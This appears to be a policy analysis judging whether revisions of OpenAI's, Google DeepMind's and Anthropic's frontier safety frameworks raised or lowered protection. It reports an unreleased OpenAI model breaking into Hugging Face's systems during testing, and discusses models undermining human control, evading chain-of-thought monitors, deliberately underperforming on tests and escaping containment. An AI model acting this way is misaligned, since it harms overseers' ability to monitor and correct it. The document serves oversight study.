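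The framework's introduction gives a partial explanation. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it needed quicker tests for more frequent releases. It would rely on automated "scalable evaluations" and check them with occasional "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports of much shorter safety reviews at the company. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

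If models can improve with little extra training, computation alone is a poor signal of when to test, which is a reason to add another trigger. The 2023 text already had two other triggers, a major algorithmic breakthrough and any "non-trivial capability change", and OpenAI dropped those as well.

The rewrite made outside checks optional. In 2023 OpenAI said qualified third parties would audit its test results, at intervals set by the advisory group. It now works with outside testers if it decides a release warrants this and such testing is available and feasible. Stein-Perlman called the new wording weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment.

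### The competitor clause

The 2025 rewrite weakened the framework by adding a competitor clause, which the 2023 version did not have. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards for a category of risk if another developer creates a model with High or Critical capability in that category and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and must also meet three conditions.

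The first is that OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This will be easiest to argue when the rival's model is already available to anyone who wants to misuse it. But a second poorly protected model can still add danger, because it may be cheaper or better at the task, or stay available after the rival has fixed its own model.

OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly. Outsiders can check this condition more easily than the first, but OpenAI did not say the announcement must come before it lowers the safeguards.

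Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. If OpenAI's safeguards had strength 5 and the rival's had strength 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. A rival with the same clause could not cite that move as a reason to drop further, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The condition therefore prevents companies that follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it permits one large drop to just above the level of the least careful developer.

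These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote. The footnote also applied when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it did not require Anthropic to be more protective than that rival. Stein-Perlman welcomed OpenAI's clause on balance. He did not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a public promise to show that it had done so was better than none. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

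Another passage could matter more in practice. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not attach the three conditions to that judgement. Read literally, the passage allows the group to accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already dangerous, and OpenAI would not have to announce the decision.

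### What OpenAI added

The most valuable addition concerns misalignment, which here means a model acting on goals its developer did not intend. The 2023 text had only one sentence on this, which covered only Critical models and did not specify what evidence would be enough. Under the 2025 text, a model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Such a model might be able to break out of the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it.

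Stein-Perlman considered this much better than the old sentence but found two weaknesses. Only the cyber category clearly triggers the safeguards, and he would tentatively have added self-improvement. Some of the suggested evidence is also poor. OpenAI lists five claims it could make, including that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions, and that other systems would catch it if it misbehaved. One claim may be enough, and OpenAI suggests it could support some of them with behavioural tests or the record of earlier models.

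He argued that testing cannot rule out a model that misbehaves only rarely. A model that takes a catastrophic action once in 100,000 runs would have a 99 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would be expected to take that action ten times in a million runs after deployment. Restricting what the model can access, another claim on the list, could reduce the harm even if the tests missed the problem.

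The change at the Critical level is a smaller gain than it seems, because the 2023 text already required safeguards during development. Under that text, OpenAI could continue developing a model if safeguards brought its score down to High, or if the work made the model safer. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is stricter while no standard exists, but OpenAI writes the standard and can end the halt by doing so.

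OpenAI also promised to publish more. In the 2025 framework, it commits to publishing information about test results for major releases and about safeguards for models above High, though it may summarise or redact this information. That is less than The Decoder reported, which was that OpenAI would release its capability and safeguards reports with each new model. The text still improves on the 2023 framework, in which OpenAI promised its reports only to the board and, with redactions, to staff. In practice, OpenAI was already publishing results, as it noted in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

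### The verdict

This table covers the obligations other than thresholds.

| Obligation | 2023 | 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels below High | Score models as Low or Medium | No levels | Weaker |
| Search for new risks | Continual | Periodic review | Weaker |
| Tests of fine-tuned versions | For every tracked category | Depend on the access users will have | Weaker |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective compute | At a checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Weaker |
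| Outside audits | Required | If OpenAI finds them warranted and feasible | Weaker |
| Risk reports to leaders | Monthly, unless they change the interval | For each covered model | Weaker |
| Information for staff | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request | Weaker |
| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | "Deprioritized" in favour of continuous testing | Weaker |
| Changing the framework | A summary of evidence for and against | A recommendation from the advisory group | Weaker |
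| Exception for careless rivals | None | Allowed on three conditions | Weaker |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards bring the score down to Medium | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Not comparable |
| Security for a High model | Designed to stop thieves getting round safeguards | A list of practices, with outside audits | Not comparable |
| Developing a Critical model | If safeguards bring the score down to High | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Stronger |
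| Misalignment in internal use | Evidence at Critical only | Safeguards from High for cyber | Stronger |
| Written case for safeguards | None | A Safeguards Report | Stronger |
| Publishing results | No duty | With major releases | Stronger |
| Models that deliberately do badly on tests | No duty | Research and better tests | Stronger |
| Reported breaches of the framework | No duty | Investigate and correct | Stronger |

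The 2023 text made a named Preparedness team responsible for the monthly reports, the scorecard and the search for new risks. The 2025 text lowered protection by assigning no duties to a team of that name. OpenAI dissolved the team in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to change the framework or transfer those duties.

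Version 2 fails the strict test on the testing interval alone. The result is the same against the previous version and the high-water mark, because the beta is the only earlier version and so is both.

The two tables contain 15 losses, nine gains and two unclear changes, if the release rule for High counts once. On the aggregate test with equal weights, the revision scores 9 − 15 = −6 before counting the removal of persuasion. It scores −8 if both unclear changes are losses and −4 if both are gains. Counting the removal of persuasion as one loss lowers the score from −6 to −7, and counting each of its four obligations separately lowers it to −10. A reader could reasonably give the rules on misalignment extra weight, but even with persuasion as a single loss, those rules would have to be worth eight ordinary obligations for the revision to pass. So much weight is hard to accept when only one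 category clearly triggers the rules and OpenAI decides what evidence is good enough.

Under the justified test, OpenAI gets some credit for explaining why retesting safeguarded models was unreliable, why it could not study nuclear weapons properly, and why it preferred continuous testing to drills. But its changelog doesn't mention the end of the compute-based interval, the narrower use of fine-tuning or the weaker promise of audits. It presents the competitor clause as a way to "clarify" OpenAI's approach, although the earlier text contained no such exception. OpenAI published no evidence for any of these four changes, and each had a narrower alternative. For example, it could have kept the old interval and used its new automated tests to reduce the work in each round.

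Under the 2023 framework, staff who proposed a change had to summarise the evidence for and against it. If OpenAI followed this procedure, some of the missing evidence may exist inside the company, but the justified test requires it to be public.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. During testing in July, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had since found that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

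No new version had appeared by early December 2026, so the revision can't be tested yet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that the revision would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and better reflect future models and the environments they work in. OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations.

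The measures OpenAI has already introduced suggest what the new text might contain. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for any reinforcement learning or testing in which its more capable models have tools, and estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. The Next Web reported that no such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

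In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify this, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

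If these practices become duties, they would restore much of the protection lost from testing during development. A safety review before each stage could catch a dangerous model that the 2025 rules would have left untested until release. But OpenAI wrote in November that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered release. If the next version adopted the November wording, it would drop that obligation while appearing stricter.

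In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments may already give outsiders more insight than the audits OpenAI promised in 2023, which covered test results and safeguards. But they are a pilot, so they don't restore the old commitment unless OpenAI writes them into the framework.

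OpenAI has also proposed another way to address the competitive pressure behind its competitor clause. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that all leading developers would observe until they could show sufficient safeguards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. If rivals accepted such limits, OpenAI would have less need of a clause that lets it lower its safeguards, and could drop it from the next version of its framework.

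## Have Google DeepMind's updates raised or lowered protection?

Google DeepMind's framework requires more in 2026 than it did in 2024, although each of its three revisions also weakened it in some way. All three revisions fail the strict test and the justified test. Versions 2.0 and 3.1 pass the aggregate test, and version 3.0 probably fails it. The improvement since 2024 is partly due to how little the company first promised.

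### Seven levels in every version

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it identifies how a model could plausibly lead to severe harm, then determines the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026, it added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of its framework. These are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

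| Ability | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining itself | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware | Removed | None | None |
| Biological weapons, non-experts | Helps a non-expert develop a known threat | Merged into a CBRN level: helps a low-resourced actor cause mass casualties | Reworded: helps low- to medium-resourced actors, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Unchanged, with a TCL added below it |
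| Biological weapons, experts | Helps an expert develop a novel threat | Removed | None | None |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | None | Added through the CBRN level | As above | As above |
| Automated cyberattacks | Fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations | Reworded: drastically cuts the cost of such attacks | Merged into the level below | None |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Lets an amateur carry out severe attacks | Reworded: cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Reworded: adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Unchanged |
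| Manipulation | None | None | Added as "exploratory" | Unchanged |
| Speeding up AI research | Could speed up algorithmic progress, for example threefold | Reworded: can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress, for example twofold | Reworded: has substantially sped up AI progress | Unchanged |
| Automating AI research | Does all of it at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Reworded: at a competitive cost | Reworded: does the work of "any team" of Google's AI capability researchers at a similar cost | Unchanged |
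| Undermining human control | None | Added: Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Kept, but "illustrative only" | Becomes a TCL |
| Doing so despite monitoring | None | Added: Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Kept, but "illustrative only" | Removed |

Each version has seven levels, but Google DeepMind has removed three of the original seven and reworded the other four.

### Version 2.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) included a level for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself. The company warned that such a model would be especially hard to constrain if well-equipped criminals backed it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) has no such level. Anthropic had already dropped its replication threshold. After OpenAI's revision in April 2025, none of the three companies required full safeguards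 for a model that could replicate in this way but do nothing more dangerous.

The revision also removed the level for helping experts develop novel biological threats. The new CBRN level covers help for "low-resourced" actors, so it may not cover help for a well-funded laboratory. But the revision extended the framework to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for the first time.

The two AI research levels are hard to compare between versions. Version 1.0 gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of significant acceleration, whereas version 2.0 used a doubling of overall AI progress. If better algorithms account for half of all progress, tripling their pace doubles the total (3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2), so the two examples may describe the same model. The cost condition for full automation changed from a fraction of the cost of human labour to a cost competitive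 with that of people who use AI tools, but such people may already do the work for a fraction of what it used to cost.

Google DeepMind weakened its testing schedule. In 2024 it was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025 it said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Both versions are statements of intent, but the 2025 version gives no interval, so a company could test once a year and still claim to meet it.

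The promise to stop became weaker too. Under version 1.0, if a model set off an early warning before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Either way, it had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. Under version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold, which is a drop from a conditional duty to an option on the scale of bindingness used here. The loss mainly affects training and limited releases, because version 2.0 requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case for each CCL the model has reached before general release.

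The largest gain is in security. Version 1.0 described five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which kept them out of reach of almost all humans, but did not specify which level any dangerous model needed. Version 2.0 recommends a RAND security level for each threshold: SL2 for CBRN and cyber abilities, SL3 for a model that speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that automates it. SL2 is modest, since in 2024 even the first step above Google DeepMind's existing security corresponded to about RAND's SL3. The company argued that actors with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal a model, and that better defences may offset a stolen model's usefulness for cyberattacks.

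Version 2.0 also added a section on deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as AI systems deliberately undermining human control. At the first instrumental reasoning level, a model is aware enough of its situation, and able enough to evade basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out its undermining control. The suggested safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's written chain of thought. Testers would check the monitor with control evaluations, which measure whether safeguards would hold even if the model were trying to get round them. A model reaches the second level when the monitor can no longer pass these evaluations, and Google DeepMind had no safeguard yet for that level. The company called this "one possible approach", but it went further than version 1.0, which had only listed misaligned AI as a subject for future work.

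### How much depends on other developers?

Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 that its security recommendations would be effective only if the whole field applied them, and "of limited social utility" if not. It went further for SL4, saying that the field as a whole had to take on this level. That statement doesn't make clear whether Google DeepMind would adopt SL4 if its rivals refused.

Under the older text, the company could also lower a recommended level if its model was no more capable than other widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) instead requires only that comparable public models have weaker security.

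The argument for this is sound, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to get. But the provision works as a competitor clause that, unlike OpenAI's, doesn't require the company to announce the change or to stay more protective than the less careful competitor. Google may also treat its security as adequate if it only matches that of similar models. For example, if the recommended protection has strength 3 and a comparable public model's protection has strength 1, Google may go down to 1 without telling anyone.

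### Version 3.0

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google added a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could plausibly result. Google called the level exploratory and warned that it might change a lot. Even so, a model that reaches it needs a safety case before any external release, which is more than OpenAI's current framework requires of a highly persuasive model.

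The most valuable change in version 3.0 is probably that it covers internal use. Version 2.0 required a safety case only before general release. Version 3.0 requires one before every external release, including limited ones. If a model reaches an AI research level, Google must also approve a safety case before using it on a large scale inside the company. Such a model can accelerate AI research without being released, so a rule that covered only releases would have missed much of the danger.

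Google also made its testing commitment firmer. Previously, it only intended to test regularly. It now assesses each new frontier model for its first external release, and again whenever a later version is materially more capable. Models it never releases externally still have no fixed testing schedule.

The revision set out risk acceptance criteria for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop or release. Google considers the risk acceptable if the model is below every CCL. If the model is above one, Google must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level and that the weights are secure enough. Google introduced these conditions with "if, for example", so it could accept a model on some other basis. When assessing misuse, Google also takes into account whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards. If so, it considers the added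 risk from its own release "likely low".

Several losses are less visible. The threshold for speeding up AI research once covered a model that "can or has been used" to do so, but now covers only one that "has been used". Suppose Google finishes a model in March that could double the pace of research, gives it to all its researchers in June, and measures the acceleration in December. Version 2.0 would recommend SL3 security from March, but version 3.0 would recommend it only from December, after the weights had spent nine months with less protection. Google also deleted the example of a twofold acceleration and the 2020 to 2024 baseline, so outsiders have less to check its judgement against.

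The replacement for the automation threshold is ambiguous. A model reaches it when it can do the work of "any team" of Google researchers who improve AI capabilities. The new threshold is much lower than the old one if "any team" means at least one team, but about the same if it means every team.

Merging the two cyber levels lowered protection at the lower end of cyber capability. Version 2.0 covered a model that made attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper, and Google DeepMind had pointed out that a stolen copy could enable such attacks at scale. A model with only that ability falls below the new level unless the attacks are high-impact and the expected harm is severe.

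Google DeepMind also demoted its work on misalignment. It kept both instrumental reasoning levels but marked the section "illustrative only", gave the levels no acceptance criteria and left out the control evaluations. It had previously written that it believed monitoring to be "an effective mitigation", but changed this to "one possible mitigation".

Google DeepMind removed the option of putting a model on hold. It also removed the rule that corporate bodies must approve the plan for a model that sets off an early warning, along with the names of three councils that might approve it. The company had said it "will" update safety cases after release, but now it "may" update them if Google thinks it necessary. SaferAI marked the revision down for this kind of discretionary language.

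### Version 3.1

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) reversed part of the retreat on misalignment. It keeps Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word but renames it the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. The duties attached to it are stronger, even though TCLs are for less than severe harm. Once a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk and will apply further safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable without them. Version 3.0 stated only that Google "may" use a monitor.

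Google's deletion of Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 removes no protection that version 3.0 had required, because Google had never attached a safeguard to that level and a model that can defeat monitoring would also meet the definition of the new TCL. But the deletion removes the only marker for the point at which monitoring stops working. Google merged misalignment and AI research into one category, and both CCLs in that category concern research. A model that was very good at evading control but mediocre at research would therefore never go beyond the tracked level, however dangerous it became.

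The other TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. A model at this level needs an assessment of the remaining risk before release, but not the full safety case that a CCL requires.

For the CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs, Google raised the recommended security from SL2 to what it calls Security Level 2+. This takes RAND's second level as its base and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include:

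- a dedicated team for insider risk;
- background checks for staff with sensitive access;
- checks of training data for signs of tampering;
- simulated attacks by highly skilled intruders;
- a response team on duty around the clock.

Google says only that the measures "may include" these, so the level sets a goal and leaves the method open. The change is still the opposite of Anthropic's insider footnote of May 2025. It concerns theft and tampering, and Google considers its ordinary controls sufficient against employees who misuse a model.

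Google also removed "for example" from its acceptance criteria, which turned an open list of conditions into a closed one. The security condition remains easy to satisfy because Google can still accept any level it "otherwise" judges adequate.

Three small changes weaken the framework. Google may now skip the full capability assessment before a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it finds the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. A more capable version of an existing model needs a new assessment only if Google also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case for safety. Version 3.0 already let Google reuse an earlier assessment that was still appropriate, so this second change may make little practical difference. Google had also promised to update the framework every year, but now it only has to review it every year.

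It is unclear whether two further edits raise or lower protection. The rules for internal use now apply to "high-risk" instead of "large scale" deployments, so they would now cover ten engineers using a model to build security systems, for example, but not a whole company using it to summarise meetings. Also, when a model triggers an early warning but Google judges it still far from the CCL, the response may now include changing the alert threshold, which could correct a badly set threshold or suppress useful warnings.

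*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member writing in a personal capacity, calls the update a meaningful improvement. The writer welcomes the tracked levels, the higher security standard and the clearer account of how Google manages risk. The writer also tentatively approves of Google's decision not to follow Anthropic and OpenAI in publishing a separate document for legal compliance.

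The reservations are mostly about who decides and on what basis. Google doesn't specify when outside experts will take part, who inside the company can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. It also doesn't explain what separates significant CBRN harm from severe harm. If the two are close, the new TCL is worth less, because it will trigger only slightly before the CCL. The writer considers the stealth level arguably the most important one to get right, and finds its definition notably vague. These are fair criticisms of the framework's strength, but most of the gaps already existed in version 3.0, so those aren't regressions in version 3.1.

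### The verdicts

This table lists the changes that count towards the aggregate test, each weighted equally. The range in brackets runs from the score if all the changes that cannot be compared were losses to the score if all were gains.

| Comparison | Weaker | Stronger | Not comparable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 with 1.0 | Self-copying models; novel biological threats; testing interval; hold | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated cyberattacks; human control; security levels; safety cases; approval of response plans; telling governments about unmitigated dangers | Known biological threats; major cyberattacks; both AI research levels | 7 − 4 = 3 (−1 to 7) |
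| 3.0 with 2.0 | Automated cyberattacks; models that could speed up research; human control; hold; security compared with other models; approval of response plans; updates to safety cases | Manipulation; tests for external release; safety cases for limited releases; internal use; yearly update | CBRN; major cyberattacks; automated research | 5 − 7 = −2 (−5 to 1) |
| 3.1 with 3.0 | Tests before low-risk releases; tests of improved versions; yearly update | CBRN tracked level; human control; Security Level 2+; closed acceptance criteria | Internal use; alert thresholds | 4 − 3 = 1 (−1 to 3) |
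| 3.1 with 1.0 | Self-copying models; automated cyberattacks; models that could speed up research; hold | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; CBRN tracked level; manipulation; human control; security levels; safety cases; internal use; telling governments; yearly review | Known and novel biological threats; major cyberattacks; automated research; testing interval | 9 − 4 = 5 (0 to 10) |

Version 2.0 would fail the aggregate test if the promise to put a model on hold counted for more than four ordinary obligations combined. That weight would be defensible for a firm commitment to pause, but it is high for this promise, because Google DeepMind could run better tests instead of pausing.

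Version 3.0 is the closest call. It would pass if the rule on internal use counted as much as three ordinary obligations, and a reader who thinks the main danger is AI systems doing AI research inside the company could reasonably give it that weight. A narrow fail is still the better verdict, because several of the losses affect that same danger. Google added a safety case for models that speed up research, but it also narrowed the definition of such models and began treating its misalignment levels as only illustrative.

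Version 3.1 passes the non-regression test by a wider margin than its score indicates, because Security Level 2+ covers three categories but counts as only one gain, and none of the three losses is large.

All three versions fail the justified test, for different reasons. Version 2.0 drops the level on self-copying models without replacing it. The new levels on human control don't cover these models, since a model can copy itself on a criminal's orders without deceiving anyone. Version 3.0 drops the lower cyber level and the option of a hold without replacing either. Version 3.1 fails only narrowly. It replaces the duty to update the framework every year with a duty to review it, and Google's changelog doesn't mention the change. Google could have justified it, since a duty to update every year could force a company to make pointless edits.

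No version of Google DeepMind's framework is the strongest on every point. Version 1.0 has the firmest promise to stop, version 2.0 has the most detailed plan for checking whether monitoring works, and version 3.1 has the best security for models that could be dangerously misused.

### Does a weak starting text make the test easy to pass?

Zach Stein-Perlman thought version 1.0 contained no real commitments, noting that it often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He found the testing plans reasonable, but the safeguards weren't tied to the test results, so Google DeepMind could have met every aim without applying any specific safeguard to any specific model. The company hadn't made clear whether "deployment" included internal use, and it was only exploring a role for outsiders. He also thought most of the thresholds were high, though he added that nobody can call a threshold too high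 without knowing which safeguards it triggers.

He was right about almost all of this. The sentence on putting models on hold comes closest to a commitment, but it depends on which safeguards Google DeepMind considers "appropriate", and the company did not specify them.

A weak first version clearly helps a developer under the aggregate test. Most of the nine gains since 2024 fill gaps in version 1.0, and Google DeepMind had already listed some of those gaps, such as misaligned AI and chemical weapons, as future work. A developer that had covered these risks from the start would get no credit for them now. A weak first version helps much less under the strict test, because a developer can also fail that test by dropping an aim. Google DeepMind failed it three times despite starting with few promises.

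The tests don't measure how protective a framework is. SaferAI graded Anthropic's version 2.2 well above Google DeepMind's version 3.0, although the Anthropic revision fails all three tests and the Google DeepMind one comes close to passing the aggregate test. If readers saw only the verdicts, a developer could improve its reputation by publishing a vague framework first and adding to it later.

One remedy is to set a floor, much as the UN committee did with its minimum core obligation. A coder could require a framework to have all five parts, from a tracked category to a rule for missing safeguards, for every risk it claims to cover. Version 1.0 would have failed because it tied no safeguard to any threshold. Version 3.1 comes much closer to passing. It forbids the external release of a model at a misuse threshold until Google has accepted the remaining risk, but has no explicit rule for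 halting the development of a model whose weights are not secure enough.

The baseline also rises as a framework improves. To pass, Google's next revision will have to keep more protections than version 2.0 did, including the duty to assess misalignment and the higher security level. Those duties may soon matter. Google assessed its newest model against the CCLs and TCLs in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level.

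The 217-page report goes well beyond the framework's requirements. It includes broad assessments of how far Google has automated its own AI research and of the risk of losing control of its models. Google said it had chosen to expand its reporting because capabilities are advancing quickly, but it could leave these assessments out of its next report without revising the framework. Mowshowitz thought the practical decisions of all three companies had seemed reasonable so far, but complained that none of them would commit to anything.

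## What would the superseded versions have required of the models of 2026?

In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 of its policy would probably have required it to stop until its security could keep out state attackers, while the current version allows it to continue. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have blocked that release if testers could still get dangerous help from the restricted model.

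### Anthropic's determination

On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

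Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of that doubling. A forecast can therefore be enough to meet the threshold before any model qualifies.

Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold had been a close call since the summer. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two but was less confident than before that this was below the threshold, as SiliconANGLE reported. METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

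Anthropic also warned investors in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

### What version 2.2 would have required

The closest match to the current threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is AI R&D-5, which covers a model that could fit two years of average progress into one. The current text measures progress against a baseline that should be at least as high as the old one, so a doubling that satisfies it should also satisfy the old pace requirement. But the old threshold required the model itself to be able to cause the acceleration, while the current text requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for much of it.

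Anthropic could have used that difference to argue in November that no model had reached AI R&D-5. But version 2.2 required it to make that case for each model that needed full testing, and to treat the model as over the threshold if it could not. It also had to predict how further training would change the results before the next round of tests. Anthropic would have struggled to predict little change while telling investors that it expected future models to double the pace. The word "uncertain" in the system card does not settle the matter alone, since a company can be uncertain about a conclusion and still think it likely.

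The old burden of proof might also have applied months earlier. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent short of a doubling. Anthropic's old baseline was 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute, so a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 1,100-fold in a year (35 to the power of 1.97), compared with 1,225-fold for a full doubling (35 × 35). The conversion is rough because the two versions measure progress differently. But a company that had to show it was safely below the threshold could not have relied on so small a gap.

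Anthropic's best defence would have been that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025. It was fairly confident that other factors had, though it also thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

**Security.** Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model at AI R&D-5, which means protecting the weights from states. Anthropic also had to describe the required safeguards before training or releasing any model that reached a threshold. This duty is especially relevant to the November determination, which Anthropic based on future models. Version 2.2 did not define ASL-4 security, so Anthropic would have had to write the standard and then meet it.

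Anthropic firmly required an argument about misaligned goals at AI R&D-4, and merely expected to need one at the higher threshold, AI R&D-5. In February 2026, it found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4.

It would have been harder still for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives results for Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of knowledge work, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1. This is a large jump between consecutive versions, though still well short of doing a whole job. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, but that is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher.

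Anthropic would therefore probably have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Its August Risk Report contains much of that argument, but it is doubtful that the report's hedged conclusion about severe misalignment would have counted as acceptable.

Version 2.2's detailed procedure for pausing covers only ASL-3 safeguards. A duty to stop at ASL-4 would have had to come from the general promise at the front of the policy, or from the conditions under which Anthropic "may deploy or store a model". Anthropic could do so if the model was far enough below the existing thresholds, or if it had ASL-3 safeguards and was far enough from the next set of thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that Mythos 5.2 was far enough from AI R&D-5, the model would have met neither condition. Read literally, the policy would then have barred the company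 from keeping the model's weights as well as from selling access to them.

Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, but this would not have solved the problem, because the missing safeguard was one against theft. Withdrawing the underlying model would also have taken Fable 5.2 off the market.

### What the current version requires

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If the evidence is unclear | Treat the model as over the threshold | Decide whether the threshold has been met |
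| Security | At least ASL-4 | Research on stronger security; about SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Misaligned goals | An argument that the risk is acceptable | Alignment assessments, with findings in Risk Reports |
| Further training and use | Not without adequate safeguards | Allowed, unless one of two situations involving rivals applies |

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to publish a report on its progress, with a review by at least one disinterested outsider. It also plans to log all critical development work, because it warned in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work. But Anthropic does not have to finish any of these plans before it trains further.

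The policy separately requires Anthropic to get an outside review of a heavily redacted report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defines this as a model that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November it concluded that the company had met the threshold but its newest released model had not, so it may have had no model that triggered this requirement.

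That gap matters because outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some information, including forecasts for future models. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

The rules on delay cover more, since one of them extends to a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Anthropic could continue, because with OpenAI at the frontier it could hardly have clear evidence that no rival was close, and it would probably also lack strong evidence that all close rivals had contained the risk.

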